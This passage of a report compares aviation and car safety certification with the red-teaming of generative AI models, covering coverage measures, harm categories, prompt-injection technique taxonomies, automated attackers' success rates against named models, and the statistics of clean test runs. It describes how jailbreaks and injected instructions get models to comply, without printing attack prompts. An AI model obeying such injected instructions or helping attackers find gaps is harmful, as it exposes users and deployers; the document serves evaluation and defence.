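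A more practical reason for regulators to trust the process is its safety record. Rushby found in 2011 that nobody had ascribed a crash in passenger service to a software error, and *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) makes the same claim for commercial aircraft with software certified under DO-178. Neither claim covers faulty requirements, which are outside DO-178C's scope, and Rushby (2015) adds in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that investigators have traced some incidents to them. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, involved such requirements. The flight-control software behaved as specified, but the specification let it push the nose down repeatedly on the reading of a single faulty sensor.

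It is also hard to know how much of the safety record is due to the objectives. Rushby mentions several other likely causes: investigators study every accident, most manufacturers have long experience, and passenger aircraft resemble one another, with major changes coming only every 10 or 20 years. AI developers replace their models within months. A regulator could give them an equally long list of objectives and still get much less safety from it.

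### How the car standards differ

ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales:

- severity, from 1 for light injuries to 3 for injuries likely to kill
- exposure, from 1 to 4, for how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous
- controllability, from 1 to 3, where 3 means that drivers or others involved would struggle to avoid the harm.

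The standard uses a table, but adding the scores gives the same level. A total of 10 means level D, the strictest, while 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below that, ordinary quality management is enough. A steering system that turns the wheels by itself on the motorway would score 3, 4 and 3, for level D. If the fault were dangerous only in a rare situation, with an exposure score of 2, it would be level B.

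Higher levels require stricter design and testing methods. As in aviation, the numerical targets apply to random hardware failures, and the target at level D is 10<sup>-8</sup> per hour. For software, the standard recommends methods, more strongly at higher levels, but sets no failure rate.

A car can also cause harm when nothing has malfunctioned. Its camera might mistake a white lorry against a bright sky for open road, even though every part works and the code meets its requirements. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with such cases. It divides driving scenarios into four groups, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers try to shrink both hazardous groups by using testing and analysis to find unknown hazards, and by changing the design to make known ones safe. The manufacturer also has to define how much remaining risk is acceptable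 and show that the car meets that limit.

ISO 21448 is the vehicle standard closest to red teaming, because both aim to turn unknown hazards into known ones. When a red team discovers a jailbreak, for example, the developer can then try to remove it. With either approach, when testers stop finding new hazards, there may be few left, or the testers may have run out of ideas. Carmakers can also drive on public roads and record the hazards they encounter, because the weather and other traffic do not adapt to defeat the car, as attackers do with an AI model. ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver trusting the assistance system too much, but not hacking or deliberate abuse.

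UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a safety standard for self-driving vehicles. It requires the developer to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for a stated use. The standard provides long lists of topics for the argument to address, and an independent assessor must examine the argument. It sets no required number of test miles and no general pass mark, so the developer must explain why its evidence is sufficient. Rushby thinks an explicit argument can suit a novel system better than a fixed list, but warns that safety cases can fail. After a Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found that its safety case was worthless.

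### Four premises and a generative model

DO-178C and ISO 26262 rest on four premises: the written requirements are complete, engineers can trace the code to them, the product stays the same after approval, and nobody is trying to cause failures. ISO 21448 and UL 4600 relax some of these premises, but no generative model satisfies all four.

Tests can show that software meets all its requirements only if somebody has written them all down. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of the aerospace companies Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explains that with machine learning, much of the intended behaviour emerges from training. These companies' systems have narrow tasks, such as recommending a cruising altitude, for which engineers can at least calculate the right answer. Nobody can do this for every prompt a chatbot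 might receive. Even the forbidden answers are hard to define, because the same explanation of how a toxin works may belong in a biology lesson or in a plan for an attack.

Providers can still write requirements for particular outputs, for example that the model must never give a synthesis route for a listed nerve agent. Testers can link their prompts to such a requirement much as avionics engineers link their tests to requirements. The premise therefore holds in part for a short list of prohibitions, but not for the model's behaviour as a whole.

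Zietsman suggests applying aviation's idea of completeness to the documents that govern an AI system, such as the system prompt, which contains the deployer's standing instructions to the model. An auditor could check whether the document defines success, explains how to verify it, and states when the instructions expire. This check seems useful and easy to do, though Zietsman is promoting his own framework for it. It cannot replace testing, because a jailbreak often works by getting the model to ignore clear instructions.

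**Traceable code.** A model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and Bezzecchi and colleagues note that engineers cannot interpret them or link them to individual requirements. This removes the protection against unwanted functions. An engineer can find the stray maintenance routine in the fire-warning software and delete it, but a language model that has learned to write malware has no separate malware routine to find. General-purpose models also have many useful abilities that nobody specified, so their developers could not follow a rule against unrequested functions even if they understood every number.

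EASA's guidance for machine learning replaces part of this chain with records of the data and training behind each version. These records help investigators trace a fault to its source, but they do not let a tester predict which prompt will trigger one.

The premise of a stable product can largely hold, because a developer can stop training a model and freeze it. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA will initially approve only models that no longer learn once they are in service. EASA expects applicants to analyse the impact of any change to the hardware or software that runs the model, and an earlier certificate does not automatically carry over.

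A provider could do the same, but it would have to freeze more than the model. New system prompts, filters or tools can change which attacks succeed, and customers may retrain the model. A red-team result should therefore apply only to the exact configuration the testers attacked. The difficulty is mainly commercial, because providers change their products often and each change would require some new testing.

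The 10<sup>-9</sup> target and the exposure scale both treat danger as something that arises by chance at a certain frequency. This is reasonable for storms and worn-out sensors, but an attacker looks for the rare case on purpose. A prompt that ordinary users would type once in a billion conversations poses little risk until somebody finds it and posts it online. After that, anyone can use it, however rarely it would come up by chance.

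Of the four premises, this one fails most completely for red teaming, which exists because of attackers. Aviation and car standards mostly treat deliberate attacks separately, as a matter of security. This separation continues in machine learning research. For example, *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) proposes a certification method for a system that identifies vehicles from military surveillance aircraft. The robustness tests include motion blur, noise and partly hidden objects, but no adversarial scenarios, although an enemy would have good reason to deceive the system.

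Aviation offers a precedent for cases in which probabilities cannot be determined. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) exempts certain evacuation equipment and emergency lighting from the usual rule that links probability to severity. Evacuations depend on so many factors that the FAA cannot determine how likely each scenario is, so it considers it acceptable to require particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability instead. An AI regulator could similarly require a model to withstand an attack of stated strength without estimating how often such attacks will happen.

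### How the two industries treat machine learning

Aircraft and car engineers have already faced several of these problems in systems much simpler than a chatbot. In aviation, they have mainly responded by keeping machine learning out of the most critical functions. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that engineers have fitted some applications, such as software that recognises runway signs, into the existing process up to level C. Above that level, the standard verification methods are not sufficient.

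The FAA began with individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how Collins Aerospace won agreement on a way to certify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. The company chose a level D function, where a pilot decides whether to follow the advice. It had to document the network's design, the conditions in which it would operate, its training data and its test results. The FAA did not relax any requirements because the network was only one component.

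EASA started with general guidance, and at first will accept only machine learning that is below levels A and B and is trained on labelled examples before use. The central concept is "learning assurance", which extends the usual development checks to the data and the training. Applicants must test the model on separate data that reflect real operating conditions and quantify how well its performance will carry over to new inputs.

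Both agencies are involved in developing a joint standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard's process in two stages. Engineers first design, train and verify the model, then show that the version installed on the aircraft preserves the properties they verified. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, the two bodies writing the standard, it covers supervised models that do not learn in service, up to level C. The standard leaves information security for separate work.

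Agreement has been slow. A first ballot drew roughly 1,800 comments, and the target date has moved from June to the end of 2026. In late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA's more basic concern is that the draft emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished model. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties, such as expected error and sensitivity to small changes in the input, and then show that the deployed system meets them. The drafters have moved in this direction too. Their presentation describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". For ordinary software, regulators accept a careful process partly because reviewers can follow the design from requirement to code. When reviewers cannot do this, regulators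 have to rely more on measurements of the product, and even more so for generative models.

EASA is also turning its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves generative AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the specifications to particular parts of aviation.

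ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the approach of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components in road vehicles. It requires developers to derive safety requirements for the component, manage its data, and argue from evidence that the remaining errors do not create an unreasonable risk. It sets no general pass mark for that argument. The document is a publicly available specification, which is a preliminary type that ISO must later revise, convert into another type or withdraw.

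In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its aviation guidance, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. Large language models are at an earlier stage. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) listed them among the emerging technologies that regulators and industry would discuss at an event that month.

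## Coverage of the ways a model can fail

Coverage is the share of the items on a list of things to test that the tests have reached. For the provider's 200 templates, those items would be the different ways the model can fail. In ordinary software, the program's own code supplies such a list, but for a generative model somebody has to decide what belongs on it.

### Coverage in certified software

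Aviation engineers run tests written from the requirements, then measure structural coverage, the share of code elements that those tests exercised. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each condition can by itself change the outcome of the decision it belongs to.

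Suppose a fire alarm should sound if the system is switched on (A) and either the front detector (B) or the rear detector (C) reports smoke. The decision is "A and (B or C)". Three conditions can be true or false in eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | A: switched on | B: front detector | C: rear detector | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | sounds |
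| FTF | false | true | false | silent |
| TFF | true | false | false | silent |
| TFT | true | false | true | sounds |

Tests TTF and FTF differ only in A, and the alarm changes, so A affects the alarm. TTF and TFF show the same for B, as do TFF and TFT for C. Checking a decision with ten conditions this way takes at least 11 tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

These tests catch mistakes that weaker criteria can miss. TTF and FTF are enough for decision coverage, but both would still give the right answer if the programmer typed "not C" instead of "C". TFF would expose the mistake, because the alarm would sound with no smoke. However, if the code sounded the alarm only when exactly one detector reported smoke, all four tests would pass with full MC/DC, and the alarm would stay silent in a fire that reached both detectors.

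In certification, coverage is mainly a way to find gaps in the tests and the requirements. When engineers find code that the tests didn't run, they look for the reason. They may have forgotten a test or a requirement, or the code may have no purpose, like a leftover maintenance routine that silences the fire alarm. Adding a test just to run the missed line would raise the coverage figure and hide the problem.

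### How well coverage predicts fault finding

High coverage is weaker evidence of good testing than it may seem. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) studied five Java programs of up to 724,000 lines. They built 31,000 test suites from random selections of the developers' own tests, then measured how many artificial faults each suite caught.

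Test suites with higher coverage usually caught more faults, but they also tended to contain more tests. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and faults caught was mostly low to moderate. It fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero for a date and time library, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for a program that handles Microsoft documents. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault finding no better than simple ones. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage should not be a quality target, and that aviation's MC/DC requirement may raise costs without necessarily improving quality.

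The evidence for the point about aviation is thin. The strictest measure in the study was related to MC/DC but required every combination of conditions, all eight for the fire alarm. The random suites also rarely reached very high coverage, whereas developers of level A software have to reach 100 per cent or explain each gap.

Holmes later co-wrote a paper criticising the method, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). Chen and colleagues point out that fixing the size of the suites can make a real relationship look weak. If the suites are large, for example, nearly all of them find the fault, so there is hardly any difference for coverage to explain. They instead built test sets for 231 real faults by adding only tests that increased coverage. These sets found the faults more often than random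 sets of the same size.

Coverage is therefore a good guide to which test to add next, but high coverage does not show that a finished test suite is good. Red teamers should not expect more from their own coverage measures.

### Neurons

The program code that runs a language model is useless as a list of things to test. The computer runs nearly the same code whatever the prompt says, so a single prompt would come close to full statement coverage. The numbers that pass through the network change from one prompt to another.

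*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed measuring how many of a network's neurons, the small units that each compute one number, are covered by tests. A neuron counts as covered if at least one test raises its number above a chosen threshold. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats this measure as the counterpart to statement coverage in software testing. In the DeepXplore experiments, a standard set of 10,000 test images covered between 58 and 84 per cent of the neurons in three networks.

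Researchers have also adapted MC/DC to neural networks. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes one version, which checks whether a change of sign in one neuron independently changes the sign of a neuron in the next layer. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022), Usman, Sun and colleagues present a tool that calculates this measure and five others, and they apply it to networks for perception and autonomy.

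A high score on plain neuron coverage can be very easy to get. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all the neurons, and adds that testers can still find new failures after coverage reaches 100 per cent. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that limited correlation for a wider range of coverage measures.

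All this work was on networks much smaller than today's language models. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on four open language models with up to 27 billion parameters. It ruled out several measures at the outset as impractical, because testers would first have to run all the training data through the model. Storing the internal states for only 8,000 queries took 5.2 terabytes.

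For the five remaining measures, Zhou and colleagues began with 1,500 ordinary questions and added either 500 paraphrases of them or 500 jailbreak prompts. A useful measure should barely rise for the paraphrases, which test nothing new, but rise clearly for the jailbreaks. Plain neuron coverage did so in the model's attention layers, which relate the words of a prompt to one another, rising by an average of 3 per cent for the paraphrases and 15 per cent for the jailbreaks. A measure based on patterns of the most active neurons rose by 33 per cent for both, so it did not separate the jailbreaks from the paraphrases.

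Zhou and colleagues used neuron activity to build a jailbreak detector that was right about 94 per cent of the time, so neuron activity evidently contains some information about jailbreaks. But recognising a jailbreak does not show that testers have tried enough kinds of them. The coverage figure also depends on the threshold, which Zhou and colleagues set at 0.1 for the smallest model and 50 for the largest.

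The more basic problem is that a tester usually cannot trace an inactive neuron to a requirement or work out which input would activate it, as an engineer can with an untested line of code. Structural coverage therefore does not carry over from certification to generative models.

### Harm categories

Testers therefore have to base their list of possible failures on something other than the model's structure. Harm categories are a natural start, because laws and company policies already name many of the outputs a model must not produce. These categories serve the same purpose as requirements in aviation. China's standard, for example, sets a minimum number of test questions for each of its 31 risks.

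*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) combines the 14 harm categories of Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies harmful text, with a list of attack styles to form a grid. Each cell pairs a type of harm with a way of asking for it. The software trains several specialised attackers to fill the grid, and it improved coverage by about 28 per cent over earlier methods.

A provider could fill the whole grid and still leave untested one of the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice requires it to assess. That risk is humans losing control over a model, and none of the grid's 14 categories corresponds to it.

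Broad categories can also hide gaps. The category for indiscriminate weapons includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as powerful explosives. A few prompts about explosives would count as covering it, although a model that refuses them may still help with a pathogen. The requirement for a fire alarm specifies the number of detectors and seconds, which determines what to test. Harm categories need similar detail for coverage of them to be informative.

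### Attack techniques

Even a detailed list of harms leaves out how an attacker asks for them. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) measures this for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email. It uses a taxonomy that sorts attacks by how the attacker constructs the text, with six classes divided into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques.

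Such a list is useful because an attacker needs only one technique that works. Suppose a model resists three classes of attack in 90, 85 and 40 per cent of cases. Testers who never try the third class will report a worst result of 85 per cent instead of 40. Letting an adaptive attacker choose freely doesn't necessarily solve this. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60 per cent of scenarios, but only 36 per cent when the attacker had to use one particular technique.

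The researchers who built AUTOPI define technique coverage as the share of techniques with at least one successful attack. AUTOPI can work through the whole taxonomy of techniques or keep refining one initial attack. They compared it with other automated attackers, including PIMiner, which draws on a library of strategies, and CtH, which learned to attack through reinforcement learning. They tested the attackers on Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, in 949 scenarios where an agent handles tasks such as banking and travel.

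| Attacker | Scenarios broken at no more than equal computing cost | Techniques with a success, out of 34 | Average number of techniques among 98 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOPI, working through the taxonomy | 42.9 per cent | 31 | 22.9 |
| AUTOPI, refining one attack | 68.2 per cent | 20 | 14.9 |
| PIMiner | 57.3 per cent | 22 | 20.4 |
| CtH | 84.1 per cent | 21 | 16.5 |

The last column is the fairest comparison of variety. An attacker with 800 successes has more chances to show a rare technique than one with 200, so Damianakis and Psounis drew many random samples of 98 successes from each attacker and averaged the number of different techniques per sample. A regulator who looked only at the attack success rate would think CtH the most thorough tester, because it broke the most scenarios by far, but over 99 per cent of its successes used the same technique.

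The figures probably favour AUTOPI somewhat, since it searches the same taxonomy that defines the score. Damianakis and Psounis tried to limit this by having a language model label each attack from its text alone. They also measured how much the attacks differed in meaning, without using the taxonomy. AUTOPI was level with PIMiner under one text-comparison model and behind it under another. On a second benchmark, with samples of only eight successful attacks, PIMiner and CtH showed more techniques than AUTOPI because each of their attacks combined several. Technique coverage can show that an attacker uses a narrow range of techniques, but small differences between scores mean little.

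Like the coverage measure of Wei and colleagues, this measure counts only successes, which is the larger difficulty for a regulator. AUTOPI also worked through the taxonomy against Claude Haiku 5.5, a more robust model, with the same limit of 529 attempts per scenario. It broke 6 of 97 scenarios, and its successes covered 9 techniques instead of 31, although the search was just as broad.

Judging a clean result requires counting every technique that testers tried, including those that failed. A test plan does not show which techniques were tried, because the software may not write the attack it is told to write. When AUTOPI worked through the taxonomy against Qwen, only 78 per cent of the attacks labelled as successes contained the requested technique. Testers therefore need to check the generated attacks before they claim to have covered a technique.

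### Trained attackers lose variety

CtH's narrowness seems to be a common result of training attackers by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. If one kind of attack works, the training does little to encourage others. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a defender in turn and found that the attacks tended to become much less varied. Two recent techniques meant to prevent this did not solve the problem.

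*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured the loss of attack diversity in three training runs. At each stage, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 forbidden requests. Software turned each attack into a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and Tava calculated the average distance between attacks for the same request.

After 12 rounds of training, this distance was 37 to 39 per cent smaller than for the untrained attacker. Over the same period, the share of requests for which the first attack worked rose from at most 4 per cent to between 58 and 85 per cent. One family of attacks made up 14 per cent of successes early in training and 63 per cent towards the end.

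The size of the loss is uncertain. The attacks grew longer during training, and longer texts tend to lie closer together. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the loss was 28 to 32 per cent. Variety rose at first in two of the runs. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing some of the results, which may exaggerate the effect. Still, all three runs ended with a clear loss, which agrees with the earlier finding by Bullwinkel and colleagues.

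A provider could buy a better automated attacker and report a higher attack success rate during development, yet test fewer kinds of attack. If the provider then trains the model to resist those attacks, the same attacker may find no failures, which would be little evidence that the model resists other kinds. A count of prompts by technique might reveal this gap, but the total number of prompts would not.

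Specialised attackers are still worth using, because they pursue a weakness further than a broad search does. With 529 attempts per scenario, AUTOPI broke 67 per cent of scenarios by refining one attack and 43 per cent by working through the taxonomy. Combining the two approaches, with some extra attempts, broke 71 per cent and covered 32 of the 34 techniques. An adequate test probably needs both a broad search and specialised attacks.

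### Conditions of use

Aviation testing also covers the conditions in which a system operates. Engineers describe these conditions in an operational design domain, which for a collision-avoidance system might include the altitudes and speeds of both aircraft. EASA expects the test data for machine learning to cover the whole domain, but it does not specify how to show that the data does so.

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure coverage. Engineers first merge closely related parameters and remove combinations that are physically impossible or clearly irrelevant to safety. They then divide each remaining parameter into ranges, called bins. Coverage is the number of bin combinations that contain at least one test, divided by the number that should contain one. Testing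 is complete only when coverage reaches 1, and until then the method lists the missing combinations.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Stefani and colleagues first divide the relative altitude of two aircraft into 100 bins, the vertical speed of each into 32, and the time until they are closest into 60. These four parameters alone give about 6.1 million combinations. In this case study, the method cut the number to check by roughly 60 per cent without dropping any combination that mattered for safety.

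A provider could describe a chatbot's domain in a similar way, by the languages it supports, the length of its conversations, the tools it can use and the file types it accepts. Some of these parameters, such as conversation length, fit the method well because they divide easily into bins. Languages have no natural order, so they don't fit it, and Stefani and colleagues leave purely categorical parameters for separate treatment. Testers can list the languages instead.

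Almost any combination of language, topic and file type can appear in a prompt, whereas the laws of motion rule out many encounters between aircraft. Model testers also cannot drop combinations for being rare, because attackers look for unlikely cases. Stefani and colleagues would let aircraft testers drop rare combinations if the certification authority agreed.

The intended domain is also too small a scope for testing. A provider may officially support 20 languages, but if the model answers in a 21st, attackers can use that language too. The list should include every condition the product allows, or the provider should block the conditions left off the list and test that the block works.

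### A language and a long conversation

Suppose the 5,000 prompts are spread evenly over the 14 harm categories, with about 357 in each. The provider accurately reports harm coverage of 100 per cent, but every prompt is a single message in English. The product supports 20 languages, and its conversations fall into three length bands: one message, two to ten messages, and more than ten.

The harms, languages and lengths form 14 × 20 × 3 = 840 combinations, and the tests covered only 14 of them, or 1.7 per cent. The model might refuse every harmful request in English but answer the same requests in Swahili. It might also comply with a harmful request in the twelfth message of a conversation, after the user has adapted to its earlier replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues train attackers to adapt in this way. The provider's report contains no evidence about either failure.

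The provider can fix this without writing more prompts by spreading the 5,000 tests over all 840 combinations. Each combination would then get about six tests, which may be too few to find a rare failure. Long conversations also cost more to run than single messages.

Adding attack techniques greatly increases the number of tests needed for full coverage. With 30 techniques, there would be 25,200 combinations. Software testers often reduce the number of tests through pairwise testing, in which every pair of values, such as a technique and a language or a harm and a conversation length, appears together in at least one test. The largest set of pairs here is 30 techniques × 20 languages, so 600 well-chosen tests would be enough. These tests could still miss a failure that occurs only when a particular harm, language and technique are combined. Covering every combination of three factors would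 take at least 8,400 tests.

Attackers also combine techniques, and Damianakis and Psounis report that the typical published prompt injection uses three. Their 132 sub-techniques form 8,646 pairs and 374,660 groups of three, so nobody can run them all in every scenario. A sensible compromise would be to test pairs for most harms and larger combinations for the worst ones, such as help with biological weapons, in line with aviation's grading by severity.

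### What a coverage figure can support

Tests for generative models can be derived from requirements, as they are in certification, provided the requirements are specific prohibitions and the conditions of use can be listed. Technique coverage can also carry over, but in a changed form, because the list of attack techniques grows as people invent new ones, whereas a program has a fixed set of statements to count. A report should therefore name the version of the taxonomy it used, and a provider should not be able to rely on an old version indefinitely.

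These measures are much better at showing that testing is inadequate than at showing that it is adequate. If a provider has run no tests in Swahili, a regulator can reject any claim about how the model behaves in Swahili, however many English tests it passed. Tests in every cell show only that the testers looked for failures in every listed area. The faulty fire alarm passed its tests with full MC/DC, and Stefani and colleagues likewise treat coverage as a prerequisite for correct behaviour, not a guarantee of it.

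The choice of list matters as much as the score. A provider that writes its own list can score 100 per cent by keeping it short, while a more careful competitor scores 60 per cent on a longer one. A regulator or a standard should therefore set at least a minimum list of harms and conditions before testing starts. Providers should also report which combinations of harm and condition they missed, because readers can't tell from a percentage whether the untested cases are mild insults in a rare language or requests about nerve agents in English.

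Even a good list does not determine how many tests each combination needs. Suppose the provider runs one test in each of the 840 combinations, and the model fails 2 per cent of the time in Swahili but never in any other language. Only 42 of the tests are in Swahili, so there is about a 43 per cent chance that the model passes all of them.

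## How much a clean result proves

A model that fails 2 per cent of the time can easily pass 42 tests, but it would almost never pass 5,000. A longer clean run can therefore rule out lower failure rates. The provider's 5,000 clean answers would rule out rates above about 0.06 per cent under ideal conditions, but the provider's test does not meet those conditions, so it proves less.

### The rule of three

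Suppose that every prompt has the same probability p of producing a failure, and that the results are independent, so a failure on one prompt makes a failure on another no more likely. The chance of n clean answers in a row is then (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

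For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur credits it to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

If a test produces 5,000 answers with no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 3/5,000, or 0.06 per cent. If the true rate were any higher, a test would produce no failures less than 5 per cent of the time. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot show that. A service that received a million prompts of this kind a day could still produce 600 failures daily.

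### Variants of one template

The provider's 5,000 prompts are not independent, because they are variants of only 200 templates. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of prompts per template, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. With 25 variants and a correlation of 0.1, which Kaur uses as an illustration, the design effect is 3.4. Dividing 5,000 by 3.4 gives an effective sample of about 1,470, and the rule of three gives a bound of about 0.2 per cent.

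This correction is approximate, because the design effect describes how clustering widens the uncertainty of an average, and the 1,470 independent trials are hypothetical. A more careful model, the beta-binomial, gives each template its own failure rate. With the same correlation, its bound is about 0.12 per cent. Kaur recommends reporting both the simple bound for the full count and one that models the clustering.

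The provider also can't estimate the correlation from a clean run, because there are no failures to check for clustering. It would have to use results from an earlier or weaker model that did fail. In the worst case, all 25 variants of a template always succeed or fail together, so the run counts as only 200 independent trials and the bound is 1.5 per cent.

Adding more variants is a poor remedy. At a correlation of 0.1, the design effect means that 200 templates are equivalent to at most 2,000 independent trials, even if the software writes a million variants of each. A regulator should therefore care more about the number of templates than the number of prompts.

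### One answer per prompt

The model answered each of the 5,000 prompts only once, but chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so they may answer the same prompt differently next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, 74 per cent drew at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

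Mistakes by the judge could explain part of this. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would flag about 63 per cent of the requests through error alone. But the same judge flagged far fewer requests for Olmo, so its error rate is probably lower than that.

Repeating all 5,000 prompts 10,000 times would take 50 million answers. Angell and colleagues reduce that number with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then sample from that version. To correct for the change, they give each harmful answer a weight. If the original model is 1,000 times less likely than the unsafe version to write an answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The average of these weights estimates the original model's failure probability for a given request.

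The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. It requires access to the model's internals, which a provider has and an outside tester often lacks. It also estimates the probability for only one exact wording. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

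### The same limit for aircraft and cars

Aviation regulators judge software by how carefully engineers developed it, partly because nobody can test it for a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli examined whether better statistics could avoid the need for such long tests. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

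Butler and Finelli also looked at reliability growth models, which predict future reliability from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent over six stages of fixing. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. AI developers who patch each jailbreak and watch the attack success rate fall face a similar problem, because the faults that remain are the ones that take longest to find.

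Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much a clean test should change an assessor's mind. Suppose the assessor starts with no opinion about the software, and it then runs for t<sub>0</sub> hours without failing. The chance that it will run for a further t hours is:

t<sub>0</sub> / (t<sub>0</sub> + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, there is therefore an even chance of another 1,000 and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of another million. To conclude from so short a test that a million more clean hours are as likely as not, an assessor must have more or less believed it before the test began.

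That belief has to come from somewhere else, such as the track record of the development method. Littlewood and Strigini show that this record is usually too short to help much. If a method has succeeded in all n projects, and the assessor again starts without an opinion, the chance that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes in five projects, that chance is 86 per cent. AI developers can infer even less from their track record, because they change their methods from one model to the next.

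*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that avionics guidance offers no advice on models that predict software reliability, because the available models did not produce results that deserved confidence.

Self-driving cars have a less demanding target, but showing that they meet it is still impractical for rare harms. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it is no worse, which matches the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so a few million miles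 without one would be enough to show that the fleet meets the human benchmark for injuries.

Strigini defended Kalra and Paddock's conclusion and added that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand. Derek Jones (2025), replying in the mailing-list exchange *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, called Kalra and Paddock's 400-year estimate silly, because 100,000 cars each driven for an hour on 250 days a year would cover the distance in 14 years. The point about fleet size is fair, but a fleet that large would already be carrying customers. AI providers can also learn from real use, since a popular model receives more prompts in a day than most tests contain. But this evidence comes too late for harms that must not happen even once.

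Model testers have one advantage in that they can run huge numbers of prompts at once. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a billion takes three billion clean answers. At a tenth of a cent each, they would cost $3 million, which a large provider could afford. Writing three billion independent prompts and scoring the answers reliably would be much harder.

### How far a clean result shifts the odds

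Kaur calculates how much a clean result should change a regulator's opinion of a model. Suppose it is either a risky model, which fails at rate p, or an acceptable one, which fails half as often. The likelihood ratio compares how probable a clean result is in each case:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]<sup>n</sup>

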